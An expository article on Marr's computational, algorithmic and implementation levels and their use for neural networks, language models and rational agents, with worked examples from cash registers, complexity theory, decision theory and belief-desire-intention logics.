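# Levels of explanation for AI systems: what they should compute, how they compute it, and what they run on

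## What are the three levels at which a computing system can be explained?

A level of explanation is a way of describing an information-processing system, and each level answers a different question about the system. The best-known division comes from David Marr (1945–1980), a British neuroscientist who worked on vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Marr wanted to separate three questions that people tend to confuse: which function a system computes and why that function suits its task, what step-by-step procedure computes it, and what parts carry out the procedure. (A function, in the mathematical sense used here, is a rule that gives an output for every input.) He developed the scheme for brains but stated it for any machine that processes information, and researchers now apply it to artificial neural networks, including the language models behind chat assistants.

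The scheme began with four levels. *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (Marr and Poggio, 1976) distinguished the nature of a computation, the algorithms for it, the mechanisms that run an algorithm, and the hardware that realises the mechanisms. Tomaso Poggio, who had been studying the visual system of the fly, later recalled that they started with cells and circuits, algorithms, and behaviour, and that Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. A theory of the computation has to state what problem an animal solves by its behaviour, as well as describe the behaviour. Marr's posthumous book *Vision* (1982) had three levels and no longer treated mechanisms as a separate one. Researchers still dispute whether three is the right number.

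In today's usual terms, the computational level describes which function a system computes and why that function suits its task. The algorithmic level describes the representations and step-by-step procedure the system uses to compute the function. The implementation level describes the parts that carry out the algorithm.

### The cash register

Marr's own example is the cash register at a supermarket checkout. What it does is add: it takes a pair of numbers to a single number, 3 and 4 to 7, and this holds however anyone writes the numbers down. But the computational level also includes a why. Why should the register add the prices and not, say, multiply them? Marr's answer does not mention the machine at all. It comes from what shoppers expect of a bill:

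- An empty basket costs nothing, and adding nothing to a basket leaves its price alone.
- The order in which the goods reach the cashier makes no difference.
- Nor does splitting them into two piles and paying for each pile.
- Buying something and then returning it for a refund comes to zero.

Multiplication does not meet these conditions, because an empty basket and a £3 loaf would together cost 0 × 3, or nothing. Marr calls it a theorem that the conditions define addition, which is slightly too strong. The rules are the axioms of a commutative group, and other operations obey them too. A shop could cube every price, add the cubes and take the cube root of the result. All four rules would hold, but two £1 loaves would cost about £1.26. A list of requirements can therefore seem complete and still allow a function that nobody intended. For prices in whole pence, adding the rule that *n* sweets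 at a penny each cost *n* pence leaves addition as the only possible operation.

Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, complain that most commentators kept Marr's question of what a system computes but dropped his question of why it computes that. Answering the second question requires looking beyond the mechanism to the environment in which it works. Their example is a group of brainstem cells that computes an integral to turn signals about the eyes' velocity into signals about their position. The cells compute an integral because the eyes' change of position is the integral of their velocity, so a network that computed anything else would point the eyes at the wrong place. Marr had a related complaint about the artificial intelligence research of his day. Researchers treated a working program as a theory of its task, and often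 they could find out whether the program would handle a given case only by running it.

Besides knowing that the register should add, its designer has to choose a way of writing numbers, which Marr calls a representation, and a procedure that works on the written signs. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Each system makes some facts obvious and others hard to see. Powers of ten are easy to spot in Arabic numerals but hard to spot in binary, and the reverse is true for powers of two.

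Different numerals also call for different procedures. To add 25 to 37 in Arabic numerals, start at the right. 7 and 5 make 12, so write 2 and carry 1; then 3, 2 and the carried 1 make 6, and the answer is 62. The binary procedure has the same shape but carries at two instead of ten. Roman numerals have no columns to carry between. One can pool the symbols of XXXVII and XXV, trade two Vs for an X, trade five Xs for an L, and read off LXII. (A numeral such as IX needs unpacking into VIIII first, and multiplication is far worse.)

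The same numerals can be added by different procedures. For example, 37 + 25 can be computed by adding the digits column by column and carrying, or by counting up 25 steps from 37. Both procedures give the same total for every pair of whole numbers, so the totals alone can't be used to tell which one was followed. But the work of counting grows in proportion to the number added, while the work of carrying grows only in proportion to the number of digits. Marr mentions other grounds for choosing between algorithms, such as how well each one tolerates small inaccuracies in its data and whether its steps can run in parallel.

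The physical realisation is what the algorithm runs on. To carry digits in addition, a machine can use a row of ten-position wheels, where a full turn of one wheel moves the next by a notch, or it can use transistors. A child adding with a pencil may be following the same algorithm as a supermarket till. Marr also gives the example of a computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, which plays noughts and crosses by a standard method that cannot lose. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI consciousness, gives the more recent examples of Python code on a laptop, C++ on a PC and a person sorting index cards by hand.

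Many algorithms can compute the same function, and many materials can run the same algorithm. Philosophers call this multiple realisation. The choices still affect one another, and *Vision* describes the levels as "coupled, but only loosely". Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, gives the example of the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies. Someone with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers will compute it with a serial algorithm, the fast Fourier transform, while someone with a laser and photographic plates will use a parallel, optical one.

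Because the three levels are only loosely coupled, each phenomenon has to be explained at the appropriate level. The physical machinery of the eye mostly explains the afterimage you see after staring at a light bulb. The Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations, needs more than a physical explanation. Presumably some network of cells in the brain does have two stable states, but Marr observes that few people would be satisfied by an account that didn't also mention that the flat drawing fits two different solid objects equally well.

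### Levels of analysis and levels of size

Levels of explanation are easily confused with levels of scale, because scientists also use the word "level" when they say that particles make up molecules or cells make up organs. Marr may have encouraged the confusion himself by introducing the subject with gas in a bottle, whose temperature and pressure nobody describes by writing an equation for each particle. In the cash register example, addition does not consist of numerals, nor carrying of gears, in the way that a gas consists of particles. Bechtel and Shagrir therefore separate levels of analysis from levels of organisation. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, call levels of explanation and levels of physical organisation orthogonal, meaning that a level of one kind does not determine a level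 of the other.

So the register's circuit board and a single transistor on it both belong to the implementation level, though they differ enormously in size. All three questions also apply to a small part, such as the component that handles one column of digits. It computes the sum of two digits and a carry, it may do this by looking up a stored table or by counting, and it may be made of brass or silicon.

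### Neural networks and language models

An artificial neural network is a long calculation laid out as layers of simple units. Each unit produces a number, its activation, from the activations of units in the layer before. Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, give the rule for unit *i*:

$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j + b_i\Big)$$

Here each $a_j$ is an activation in the previous layer, $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the connection from unit *j* to unit *i*, and $b_i$ is a constant called the bias, which people usually count among the weights. ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Suppose two units have activations 0.5 and 2, their connections to a third unit have weights 3 and −1, and the third unit's bias is 1. The sum is 1.5 − 2 + 1 = 0.5, so the activation is also 0.5. With a bias of 0, the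 sum would be −0.5 and the activation 0. Other networks use other nonlinear functions in place of ReLU, but they too generally apply them to a weighted sum of activations.

Developers choose an objective, a numerical score of how well the network does on examples. A training program, not a person, then sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time to improve the score. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with each input.

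A language model is a network that developers train to predict text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the steps for the transformer, the design behind all modern language models. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. In these layers, the numbers for each token pick up information from earlier tokens, so "bat" may lose its animal associations if "baseball" came before it. The network then outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The training objective is to predict the token that actually comes next. To write a passage, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers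 usually train the network further on instructions and on human ratings of answers, and it is harder to say which function the finished network computes than the simple objective suggests.

### Where a network's implementation level lies

The three levels seem at first to apply easily to neural networks. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from grammar. A claim at the computational level would be that a model can complete sentences grammatically. At the algorithmic level, the claim might be that the model first locates the subject, then identifies whether it is singular or plural, then finds a matching verb. At the implementation level, a researcher would point to the set of neurons that encodes singular or plural.

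The builder of a cash register picks an algorithm and then finds parts to run it. A trained network is harder to explain because nobody picked its algorithm, and a researcher can read every weight without knowing what procedure the weights carry out. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, note that without some way of interpreting the network, the only "algorithm" one can give is the forward pass, the arithmetic that takes an input through the layers to an output. That answer is true but nearly uninformative, because it fits both a network that translates French and a network of the same design whose different weights make it produce gibberish. They also warn against confusing the algorithm that trains a network with the one the network has learned, an easy mistake because the training algorithm is the one somebody wrote down.

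Authors also disagree about which level a network's parts belong to. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, place artificial neurons and circuits at the implementation level. (A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that, according to a researcher, carries out one identifiable computation.) Work by He and colleagues does the same, and Vilas and colleagues call the network a "virtual substrate", the counterpart of brain tissue. The chips that run the network play little part in these accounts.

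Keller and Eisenmann place circuit analysis at the algorithmic level instead, and describe the substrate on which language models run in terms of logic gates. They are not entirely consistent, since they put the study of single neurons at the implementation level. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) deliberately uses both placements. Its example is an agent that learns to play Atari games. For the agent as a whole, the algorithm is a rule for learning from rewards, and the design of its neural network is part of the implementation. For the vision network inside the agent, the network's design is the algorithm, and the choice of processor is the implementation.

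The trouble seems to lie in the word "implementation". *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025), which concerns human cognition, points out that it can mean realising an algorithm within a computational architecture, or realising that architecture in some physical material. The 1976 scheme had a level for each. Marr listed adders, multipliers and memories under mechanisms, and transistors, neurons and synapses under the components below. When three levels replaced four, mechanisms lost their own level, and readers have disagreed about which of the remaining levels they belong to. Hamrick and Mohamed, for example, consider returning to four levels by splitting the algorithmic one.

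This hardly matters for a mechanical till, but it matters for a neural network, which falls between the algorithm and the hardware. According to *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026), a network on an ordinary chip is a graph of weights and operations that a stream of instructions carries out, so the same weights can run on a different chip. The paper proposes a mesh of devices whose electrical conductances are the weights, so that running the network needs no program. *Beyond Silicon* (2026) draws the same contrast between conventional hardware, which implements neural networks through Boolean logic, and materials whose physical interactions do the computing directly. This is multiple realisation again, one level further down, because different hardware can implement the same network just as it can implement the same algorithm.

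From here on, the implementation level of a neural network means its weights and activations. The number formats, low-level software and chips it runs on are its physical realisation, one step below. A circuit, taken as a set of units and connections, then belongs to the implementation level, and the procedure it carries out belongs to the algorithmic level. A single study often describes both, which partly explains the disagreement over which level such studies belong to, and Ku and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks "blur the line" between the two. The physical realisation can still affect the function a network computes, though this usage makes that easy to overlook. For example, storing the weights in a coarser number format rounds them, which slightly changes the function.

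## How do the levels constrain one another, and are three the right number?

Marr described the levels as loosely coupled, meaning that there is plenty of choice at each level and that explaining one raises issues "rather independent of the other two". He also advised starting at the top level, with the function and its purpose, and researchers still argue about that advice.

### Should the computational level come first?

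Marr thought an algorithm is easier to understand from the problem it solves than from the machinery that runs it. He wrote that studying perception through neurons alone is like studying bird flight through feathers alone. Bechtel and Shagrir report a similar argument from the psychologist Nick Chater and colleagues, about a pocket calculator with unfamiliar symbols on its keys and display. Someone who first realises that the calculator adds has a fair chance of working out how it does so, but it is much harder to work out how it operates first and then infer that it adds.

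Research on hearing provides a successful example. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right, and in 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed a way for a nervous system to turn that delay into a direction. Signals from the two ears enter a row of cells from opposite ends, and each cell responds only if both signals reach it together. When the sound comes from straight ahead, the signals meet in the middle. When it comes from the left, the left ear's signal starts first and they meet further to the right, so the position of the responding cell gives the direction. Biologists found evidence of such delay lines only decades later, in the owl's brainstem.

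Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, accepts this case but calls the problem an easy one. Pillow, a neuroscientist who used to teach the scheme, accuses Marr of favouring the computational level at the expense of the others. For a hard problem such as recognising objects, it is difficult to state the function usefully in advance. Marr's theory of vision relied on finding the sharpest changes in brightness, which often mark the edges of objects, and on building a sketch of the visible surfaces. Pillow describes these ideas as dead ends, overtaken by learning algorithms trained on large datasets. Meanwhile, brain recordings revealed things that nobody had derived from an analysis of the task, such as grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves around.

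This is better evidence against Marr's order of work than against the computational level itself. Someone training an object recogniser still has to choose the examples and the score, and that choice partly decides what the network should compute. But the trainer can skip explaining how an image determines which object is in it, which Marr thought had to come first. Bechtel and Shagrir defend the computational level, but they also think Marr was too optimistic. He assumed that facts about the environment would make the function apparent, but often they don't, and a mistaken idea of the task spoils the explanations built on it.

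Pillow's article came out of a debate at Cambridge, in which Máté Lengyel took the other side. In *Towards a Computational Model of Reality*, Mueller and Palmer summarise Lengyel's position as pluralistic and building on Marr's insight.

Pillow also doubts that the levels separate as neatly in brains as they do in digital computers. A programming course can define the problem of sorting a list, compare algorithms for it, and leave the choice of machine until later. But if the connections in a brain are themselves the computation, nobody can study the computation while ignoring them. An artificial network's design and training rule likewise strongly affect what it can compute. According to *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision*, even Poggio came to question whether the levels are separable.

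### From optimal behaviour to optimal algorithms

In 1990 the psychologist John Anderson turned Marr's advice into a research method called rational analysis. The researcher states the goals of a cognitive system, models the environment it is adapted to, and assumes as little as possible about its computational limits. The researcher then works out the best possible behaviour under these assumptions, compares it with what people do, and revises the model if the prediction is wrong. Researchers have used the method to explain some apparent errors, such as the gambler's fallacy, as habits that work better in everyday life than in the laboratory.

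Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, object to the assumption about limits. The best solution often takes far too long to compute, so rational analysis cannot explain mistakes that people make because they are short of time or memory. In resource-rational analysis, the researcher also specifies which operations a mind has available and what each one costs, and then derives the best algorithm as well as the best behaviour. Slightly simplified, the rule is:

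$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H} \Big( \mathbb{E}[\text{value of the result of } h] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost of running } h] \Big)$$

$H$ is the set of procedures the mind can run, $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over what might happen, and the cost is the time and mental capacity that a procedure takes away from other tasks. The best procedure, $h^*$, is the one with the largest difference.

Lieder and Griffiths describe someone who is offered seven gambles and wants to win at least $5. Every payoff of the second gamble is between $5.50 and $9.75, so the person takes it without looking at the other five. Herbert Simon named this procedure satisficing. Whether it is better than studying all seven depends on how much the time spent looking is worth. Suppose, using invented figures, that a full search finds a gamble worth $9 on average, while satisficing finds one worth $7.50 after two looks. If each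 look takes 50 cents' worth of time, the full search is worth 9 − 3.50 = $5.50 and satisficing 7.50 − 1 = $6.50. If each look takes only 10 cents' worth, the full search is better, at $8.30 against $7.30. The problem is the same in both cases, but the speed of the machinery changes which algorithm is best.

People don't have to do this calculation before choosing a gamble. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution, childhood development and learning have already found good, though not necessarily perfect, procedures. For example, in one kind of experiment, people watch moving dots and judge whether more are going left or right. A standard model adds up the evidence for each side until the difference reaches a threshold. Rafal Bogacz and colleagues calculated the threshold that earns the most points per second, and a later comparison found that people gather more evidence than this threshold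 requires before they answer.

When a prediction fails in this way, the method allows the researcher to revise the assumed operations and costs. This perhaps makes it too flexible, because almost any behaviour is optimal if one may invent a hidden cost. The method is most convincing when someone has measured the costs separately. Still, it commits a researcher to more than a purely computational theory does. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* complains that neuroscientists use Marr's levels as a "rhetorical escape hatch" when they say that the brain reasons by the laws of probability without saying what procedure it uses. A resource-rational model specifies a procedure and predicts response times as well as answers.

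### Functions that take too long to compute

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, links function and algorithm more generally. *Logic and Complexity in Cognitive Science* (Isaac, Szymanik and Verbrugge, 2014) explains how psychologists use it to infer that people who appear to be solving a problem with no efficient solution must really be solving an easier one.

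Van Rooij calls the underlying principle the tractable cognition thesis in *Tractable Cognition* (2003) and develops it further in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008). The thesis is that minds compute only tractable functions, which are those a system can compute with a realistic amount of time and memory. Tractable is usually defined as "computable in polynomial time", which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, is too fast.

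One of van Rooij's examples is the vertex cover problem, which can be pictured as planning a party. A host has *n* possible guests and a list of the pairs who have quarrelled, and wants to remove as few people as possible so that no quarrelling pair attends. One method is to check every possible guest list. Each person is either on or off the list, so there are 2ⁿ lists. The times below are for a computer that checks a billion lists a second.

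| Possible guests | Guest lists to check | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 1 second |
| 50 | about 1.1 million billion | 13 days |
| 60 | about 1.15 billion billion | 37 years |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

Better methods exist, but vertex cover is NP-hard, and computer scientists assume that no polynomial-time method exists for any NP-hard problem.

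A host with 100 possible guests could keep striking off whoever has the most quarrels left. That takes roughly *n*² steps, or 10,000, but it sometimes removes too many people. Suppose Ann has quarrelled with Bob, Carl and Dee, and each of those three has also quarrelled with one other guest. The quick method removes Ann first, which leaves three separate quarrels, so it has to remove four people in all. Removing only Bob, Carl and Dee would have been enough. A host who uses the quick method is therefore not computing the smallest set of people to strike off, even though it looks that way at most parties, so the description at the computational level has to change.

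Isaac and colleagues point out that many NP-hard functions cannot be approximated efficiently either. Anyone who argues that the host computes the right function approximately therefore has to show that the approximation is easier than the original problem.

Van Rooij thinks that requiring polynomial time is too strict, because a problem may be hard only when one particular feature of the input is large. At the party, that feature could be *k*, the number of people the host is willing to remove from the guest list. The host can pick any quarrel and, since one of the two people must go, try removing each in turn. In each case the host picks a remaining quarrel and does the same, abandoning any line of choices that would remove more than *k* people. If *k* is 5, there are at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 stages to examine, however long the guest list is. A hundred guests can have at most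 4,950 quarrels, so reading through all of them at every stage takes only about 312,000 steps. This method never misses a solution that removes five people or fewer. If *k* is 50, though, there are again far too many stages to examine.

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if its solution time is a polynomial in the input size *n* multiplied by a factor that depends only on a parameter *k*, though that factor may grow very fast. According to the fixed-parameter version of the thesis, minds compute only functions of this kind, with parameters that are small in practice. *A Note On Tractability and AI* (2013) applies the same idea to artificial intelligence and treats even exponential growth in *k* as acceptable if *k* is guaranteed to be small.

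Critics object that complexity theory deals with the worst case as inputs grow without limit, whereas people mostly face small, ordinary inputs. Isaac and colleagues concede some of this, since an algorithm that takes *n* to the power 98,466,506,514,687 steps runs in polynomial time but is useless even for small inputs. They propose studying average cases and fixed parameters as well, and judging the approach by the experiments it suggests. For example, people recognise up to three or four objects at a glance, take steadily longer for each extra object up to about 15, and then start estimating, and these changes in timing suggest that they switch algorithms.

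The evidence for the theses is mixed. *Tractability and the computational mind* reviews several cases in which the polynomial-time version fails and the fixed-parameter version holds, and one case of social reasoning in which the tasks people find difficult are not the ones with high complexity. The thesis is most useful for ruling out proposed functions. It is less useful for choosing among those that remain, because many functions are tractable and most of them have nothing to do with minds.

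The filter applies to machines too. Computer scientists generally accept that switching between realistic kinds of computer, including neural networks, changes the time a problem takes by at most a polynomial amount. Running a thousand processors in parallel makes the work at most a thousand times faster, which hardly helps against exponential growth. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) uses this to test instructions that people might give to an ethical machine, such as always choosing the plan with the best consequences. Most of the problems that Stenseke derives from ethical theories are intractable, and the paper concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. A designer who specifies "the best" action in such cases has described a system that no one could build, and still has to decide what is good enough.

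### Behaviour with no tidy function

Both resource-rational analysis and complexity theory assume that a system has a function worth stating. James McClelland and colleagues questioned this in *Letting Structure Emerge* (2010). They argued that thought and language emerge from many simple processes, none of which is itself reasoning. On this view, rules and categories are abstractions that are sometimes useful and often misleading. The English past tense illustrates the idea. Most verbs add "-ed", but "keep", "sleep" and "weep" share a different pattern. A network can learn such half-regular patterns from examples without containing a rule for either group. A precise statement of the function from verbs to their past tenses might be almost as long as a list of the verbs.

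Ku and colleagues argue that looking for a function is useful even if a system only roughly approximates an ideal solution, because its departures from the ideal show what an account of its algorithm needs to explain. They also report a case in which very untidy behaviour follows from a simple function. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, to count the letters in a list. The model was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% when the answer was 29. This gap doesn't follow from the rules of counting, but McCoy's group predicted the general pattern from the training objective. A network trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, and 30 is presumably more common than 29.

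The untidiness showed that "counts letters" was a poor description of what GPT-4 was doing, while a different computational description worked fairly well. McClelland's side can still point out that this description leaves out a lot. It predicts which of the two answers will be harder, but only the mechanism can explain why the figure is 17% rather than 60%.

### More levels, or fewer

Bechtel and Shagrir keep all three levels because each explains something that the others cannot. Critics most often doubt this of the algorithmic level, because they think a full account of the parts would already include how they are organised. Bechtel and Shagrir reply with an arrangement found in many cells, in which two components suppress each other. Pairs made from a wide range of components can act as a switch that needs a strong signal to turn on and stays on until the signal is much weaker. Someone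 who recognises the pattern can predict roughly what the pair will do without simulating every molecule, and a list of the molecules alone would not show what different switches have in common.

They also think that research at each level can narrow the search at the others. The information available in an environment limits which algorithms could work there, and the available parts limit which algorithms a system could run. Knowing the algorithm can also lead a researcher to look for the regularity in the environment that the algorithm exploits.

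Several proposals for further levels start from the question of cognitive architecture, which Marr's three levels leave out. An architecture is the set of memories and basic operations that a mind uses for all its tasks. Marr analysed one task at a time, but *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture* notes that other theorists of his day proposed similar levels for whole architectures. There is a good case for giving architecture its own level, because many algorithms can run on one architecture and many materials can realise it. Marr and Poggio's level of mechanisms, which Marr later dropped, had partly covered it.

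According to Pillow, Poggio's *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012) expanded the framework to seven levels by adding learning above the computational level, along with evolution and finer divisions of the hardware. Learning matters for neural networks because it explains why a network has the algorithm it has. But training has its own function, algorithm and implementation, so we can analyse it as a second system instead of adding a level to the analysis of the network.

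Pillow also cites C. J. Maley's argument for only two levels in analogue computation. If a voltage represents a number by being proportional to it, describing how the representation changes already describes the physical process. Pillow concludes from the many rival schemes that Marr's three levels are arbitrary, but the schemes may differ only because people ask different questions.

In the most recent proposal, the number of levels depends on the question. *From cacophony to hierarchy*, which Google DeepMind researchers and others published in 2026, examines what consciousness depends on and finds that Marr's implementation level combines three different answers. According to some theories, consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another; according to others, on the functions of a living organism; and according to others, on the interaction between an organism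 and its surroundings. The paper gives each answer its own level, which makes five with Marr's other two. It includes a level only if some serious theory locates consciousness there and the level above cannot express the properties that the theory relies on. It allows for more levels if new theories need them.

Their scheme is less suited to explaining why a system computes what it does. It reduces Marr's computational level to a mapping from inputs to outputs, and it moves the environment, which Marr used to explain the "why", from the top of the hierarchy to the bottom. Two identical circuits could compute the same integral, one to control an eye and the other to measure the water in a tank, and a description of the circuits alone would not show this difference in purpose.

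## How can one say what an agent should do without saying how it does it?

In computer science, an agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. It computes a function from everything it has perceived so far to its next action. Nobody can write out this function the way they can write out the rules of addition, because there are far too many possible histories of perception. Designers and philosophers therefore usually specify an agent indirectly, by stating what it wants and what it knows and letting its actions follow from these.

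### Acting on what one knows

Engineers already described computers at several levels, from electronic devices up to programs that manipulate symbols. In *The Knowledge Level* (1981), Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, proposed one more level immediately above the program. A description at the knowledge level lists an agent's goals, its possible actions and what it knows. A single law, which Newell called the principle of rationality, connects them. If the agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action.

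Knowledge in this sense is separate from the way a system represents it. One of Newell's examples is the problem of whether dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a chequered board when two opposite corners are removed. A program that tries out arrangements of dominoes has too many to check. A program that counts colours finishes at once. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one of each, so the task is impossible. Both programs start from the same facts, and they have the same knowledge-level description.

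This makes the knowledge level overestimate what real agents can do. According to a summary by Murdock (1997), an agent's knowledge includes everything it could infer from its information. By that definition, anyone who knows the rules of chess would know the best move in every position. The law also doesn't specify what an agent should do when two of its goals conflict.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had described three stances a person can take to predict a system, such as a chess computer they are playing against. From the physical stance, one predicts the computer's next state from its present physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, one relies on knowing how it was meant to work and assumes that it isn't broken. From the intentional stance, one treats it as having beliefs and desires. The forum post *Grokking the Intentional Stance* describes this last procedure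 as choosing beliefs and desires to attribute to the agent, reasoning from them to what it ought to do, and predicting that it will do it. A player who expects the computer to take an undefended queen is using the intentional stance and doesn't need to know anything about the code.

Dennett's three stances only partly match Marr's three levels, though teachers sometimes present them as one scheme. Lecture notes from HBCSE, an Indian centre for science education, call them "essentially the same". The physical stance roughly matches the implementation level, but the other two stances fit badly. *The Intentional Stance*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, uses the example of a clockwork clock. Someone who knows that the clock was built to tell the time can predict that it will show five o'clock in 15 minutes. This prediction comes from the design stance, but it uses the clock's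 function, which belongs to Marr's computational level. Someone who knows the gear ratios is also using the design stance, but Marr would put that knowledge at a lower level.

The intentional stance and the knowledge level ignore procedures, as Marr's computational level does, but they differ from it in what they explain. A cash register has a clear computational description, but little is gained by attributing beliefs to it. Marr also used facts about the environment that the system need not know, such as what shoppers expect of a bill, whereas Newell and Dennett used the agent's own beliefs, which may be false.

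Newell and Dennett disagreed. Newell thought the levels of a computer system are features of the physical world, whereas in Dennett's early account, something is an intentional system only in relation to the strategy of someone trying to predict it.

### The best action and the best program

Decision theory gives a more exact specification. It replaces goals with utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is, and replaces knowledge with probabilities. The agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility:

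$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Here *o* runs over the possible outcomes, *P* is the probability of an outcome given the action, and *U* is its utility. Suppose a sorting machine estimates a 70% chance that a smudged address is in Leeds. A correct delivery has a utility of 10, a wrong one −20, and passing the letter to a human 0. Sending the letter to Leeds has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so the machine should send it. If the chance were 60%, the expected utility would be −2, and the machine should pass the letter to a human.

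The formula leaves open how the machine calculates, but it also ignores the time that the calculation takes. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, deal with this by separating three things that a specification can easily run together. The agent function *f* maps each history of perceptions to an action. The program *l* is one of the programs $\mathcal{L}_M$ that a machine *M* can run. Running *l* on *M* produces some agent function, written Agent(*l*, *M*). Let *V*(*f*, **E**) be the average utility of the events that *f* brings about across a set of environments **E**. Perfect rationality and bounded optimality are then:

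$$f_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{f} V(f, \mathbf{E}) \qquad\qquad l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(\mathrm{Agent}(l, M), \mathbf{E})$$

The first formula gives the best of all functions, whether or not any machine could compute them in time, while the second gives the best program for one particular machine. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would find the best move but lose on time, so its agent function is not the ideal one.

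Russell and Subramanian also use a mail sorter as an example. The first three decision procedures in the table, along with their average values and running times, come from a small case in the article. The table adds an invented fourth procedure that is always right, and a second machine that is twice as fast.

| Procedure | Average value | Time on slow machine | Time on fast machine |
|---|---|---|---|
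| Quick | 0.2 | 2 seconds | 1 second |
| Medium | 0.5 | 5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Careful | 0.7 | 7 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
| Exhaustive | 1.0 | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |

Suppose each letter must leave within 6 seconds. The ideal agent function sends every letter to the right place in time and has a value of 1, but neither machine can compute it. Russell and Subramanian prove that with a fixed deadline, the best program is the single most valuable procedure that finishes in time. That is the medium procedure on the slow machine and the careful one on the fast machine. The slow machine's best program therefore makes many mistakes compared with the ideal function, but the exhaustive procedure would do worse there because no letter would leave in time.

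A specification can take account of the hardware without saying which algorithm to use. Resource-rational analysis applies much the same idea to human thinking. The utility function is part of the designer's specification, and the program need not represent it.

Finding the best program is hard. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs, and Russell and Subramanian say they have not identified the best one for chess. Their proofs cover simple machines that run ready-made procedures in sequence. For harder cases they offer a weaker standard, which a program meets, roughly, if it would do as well as the best program when given a machine faster by some constant factor.

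### Logics of belief, desire and intention

Expected utility does not represent commitment. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions are more than beliefs and desires, because a person who has decided to take the nine o'clock train normally stops comparing trains and starts planning around that one. *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) formalizes this idea in logic. It defines an intention in terms of a persistent goal, which an agent believes it has not yet reached and will not give up until it believes that it has succeeded or that success is impossible.

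Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treated belief, desire and intention as three separate basic attitudes, and let time branch into many possible futures. One of their rules of commitment is, in slightly modernised notation:

$$\mathrm{INTEND}(\mathsf{AF}\,p) \rightarrow \mathsf{A}\big[\mathrm{INTEND}(\mathsf{AF}\,p)\ \mathsf{U}\ (\mathrm{BEL}(p) \lor \neg\mathrm{BEL}(\mathsf{EF}\,p))\big]$$

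**A** means "in every future", **E** means "in at least one future", **F** means "eventually" and **U** means "until". An agent that intends to make *p* true keeps that intention until it believes *p* is true or no longer believes *p* is possible. This is a specification in the strict sense, since any program that behaves this way satisfies it.

Working systems that used the same vocabulary already existed, notably the Procedural Reasoning System, which Georgeff had helped to develop. It kept its beliefs as a list of facts and took its plans from a library that programmers had written. In the logics, an agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds it considers possible, so it believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real system does. Proving formulas in such logics was also much too slow for an agent that had to act, so the systems did not use the logics to decide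 anything, and it was unclear how the two were related.

Rao (1996) started again from the systems and defined *AgentSpeak(L)*, a small programming language that captures how they worked, with exact rules for running a program. Each plan has a triggering event, a condition and a list of steps. In Rao's example, a robot clears waste from a road. The event is that waste appears in a lane, and the condition is that the robot is in that lane and has the bin's location stored. The steps are to pick up the waste, get to the bin and drop it. When an event occurs, the interpreter finds the plans with a matching trigger, discards those whose conditions fail, and chooses one of the rest. It then carries out that plan one step at a time. "Get to the bin" is itself a goal, which triggers another plan.

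An intention in AgentSpeak(L) is a stack of partly completed plans, which a programmer can inspect. But the rules of commitment no longer hold by definition. Whether an agent keeps its intentions depends on its plans and on how its interpreter chooses among them, so someone has to prove that a given agent follows the rules.

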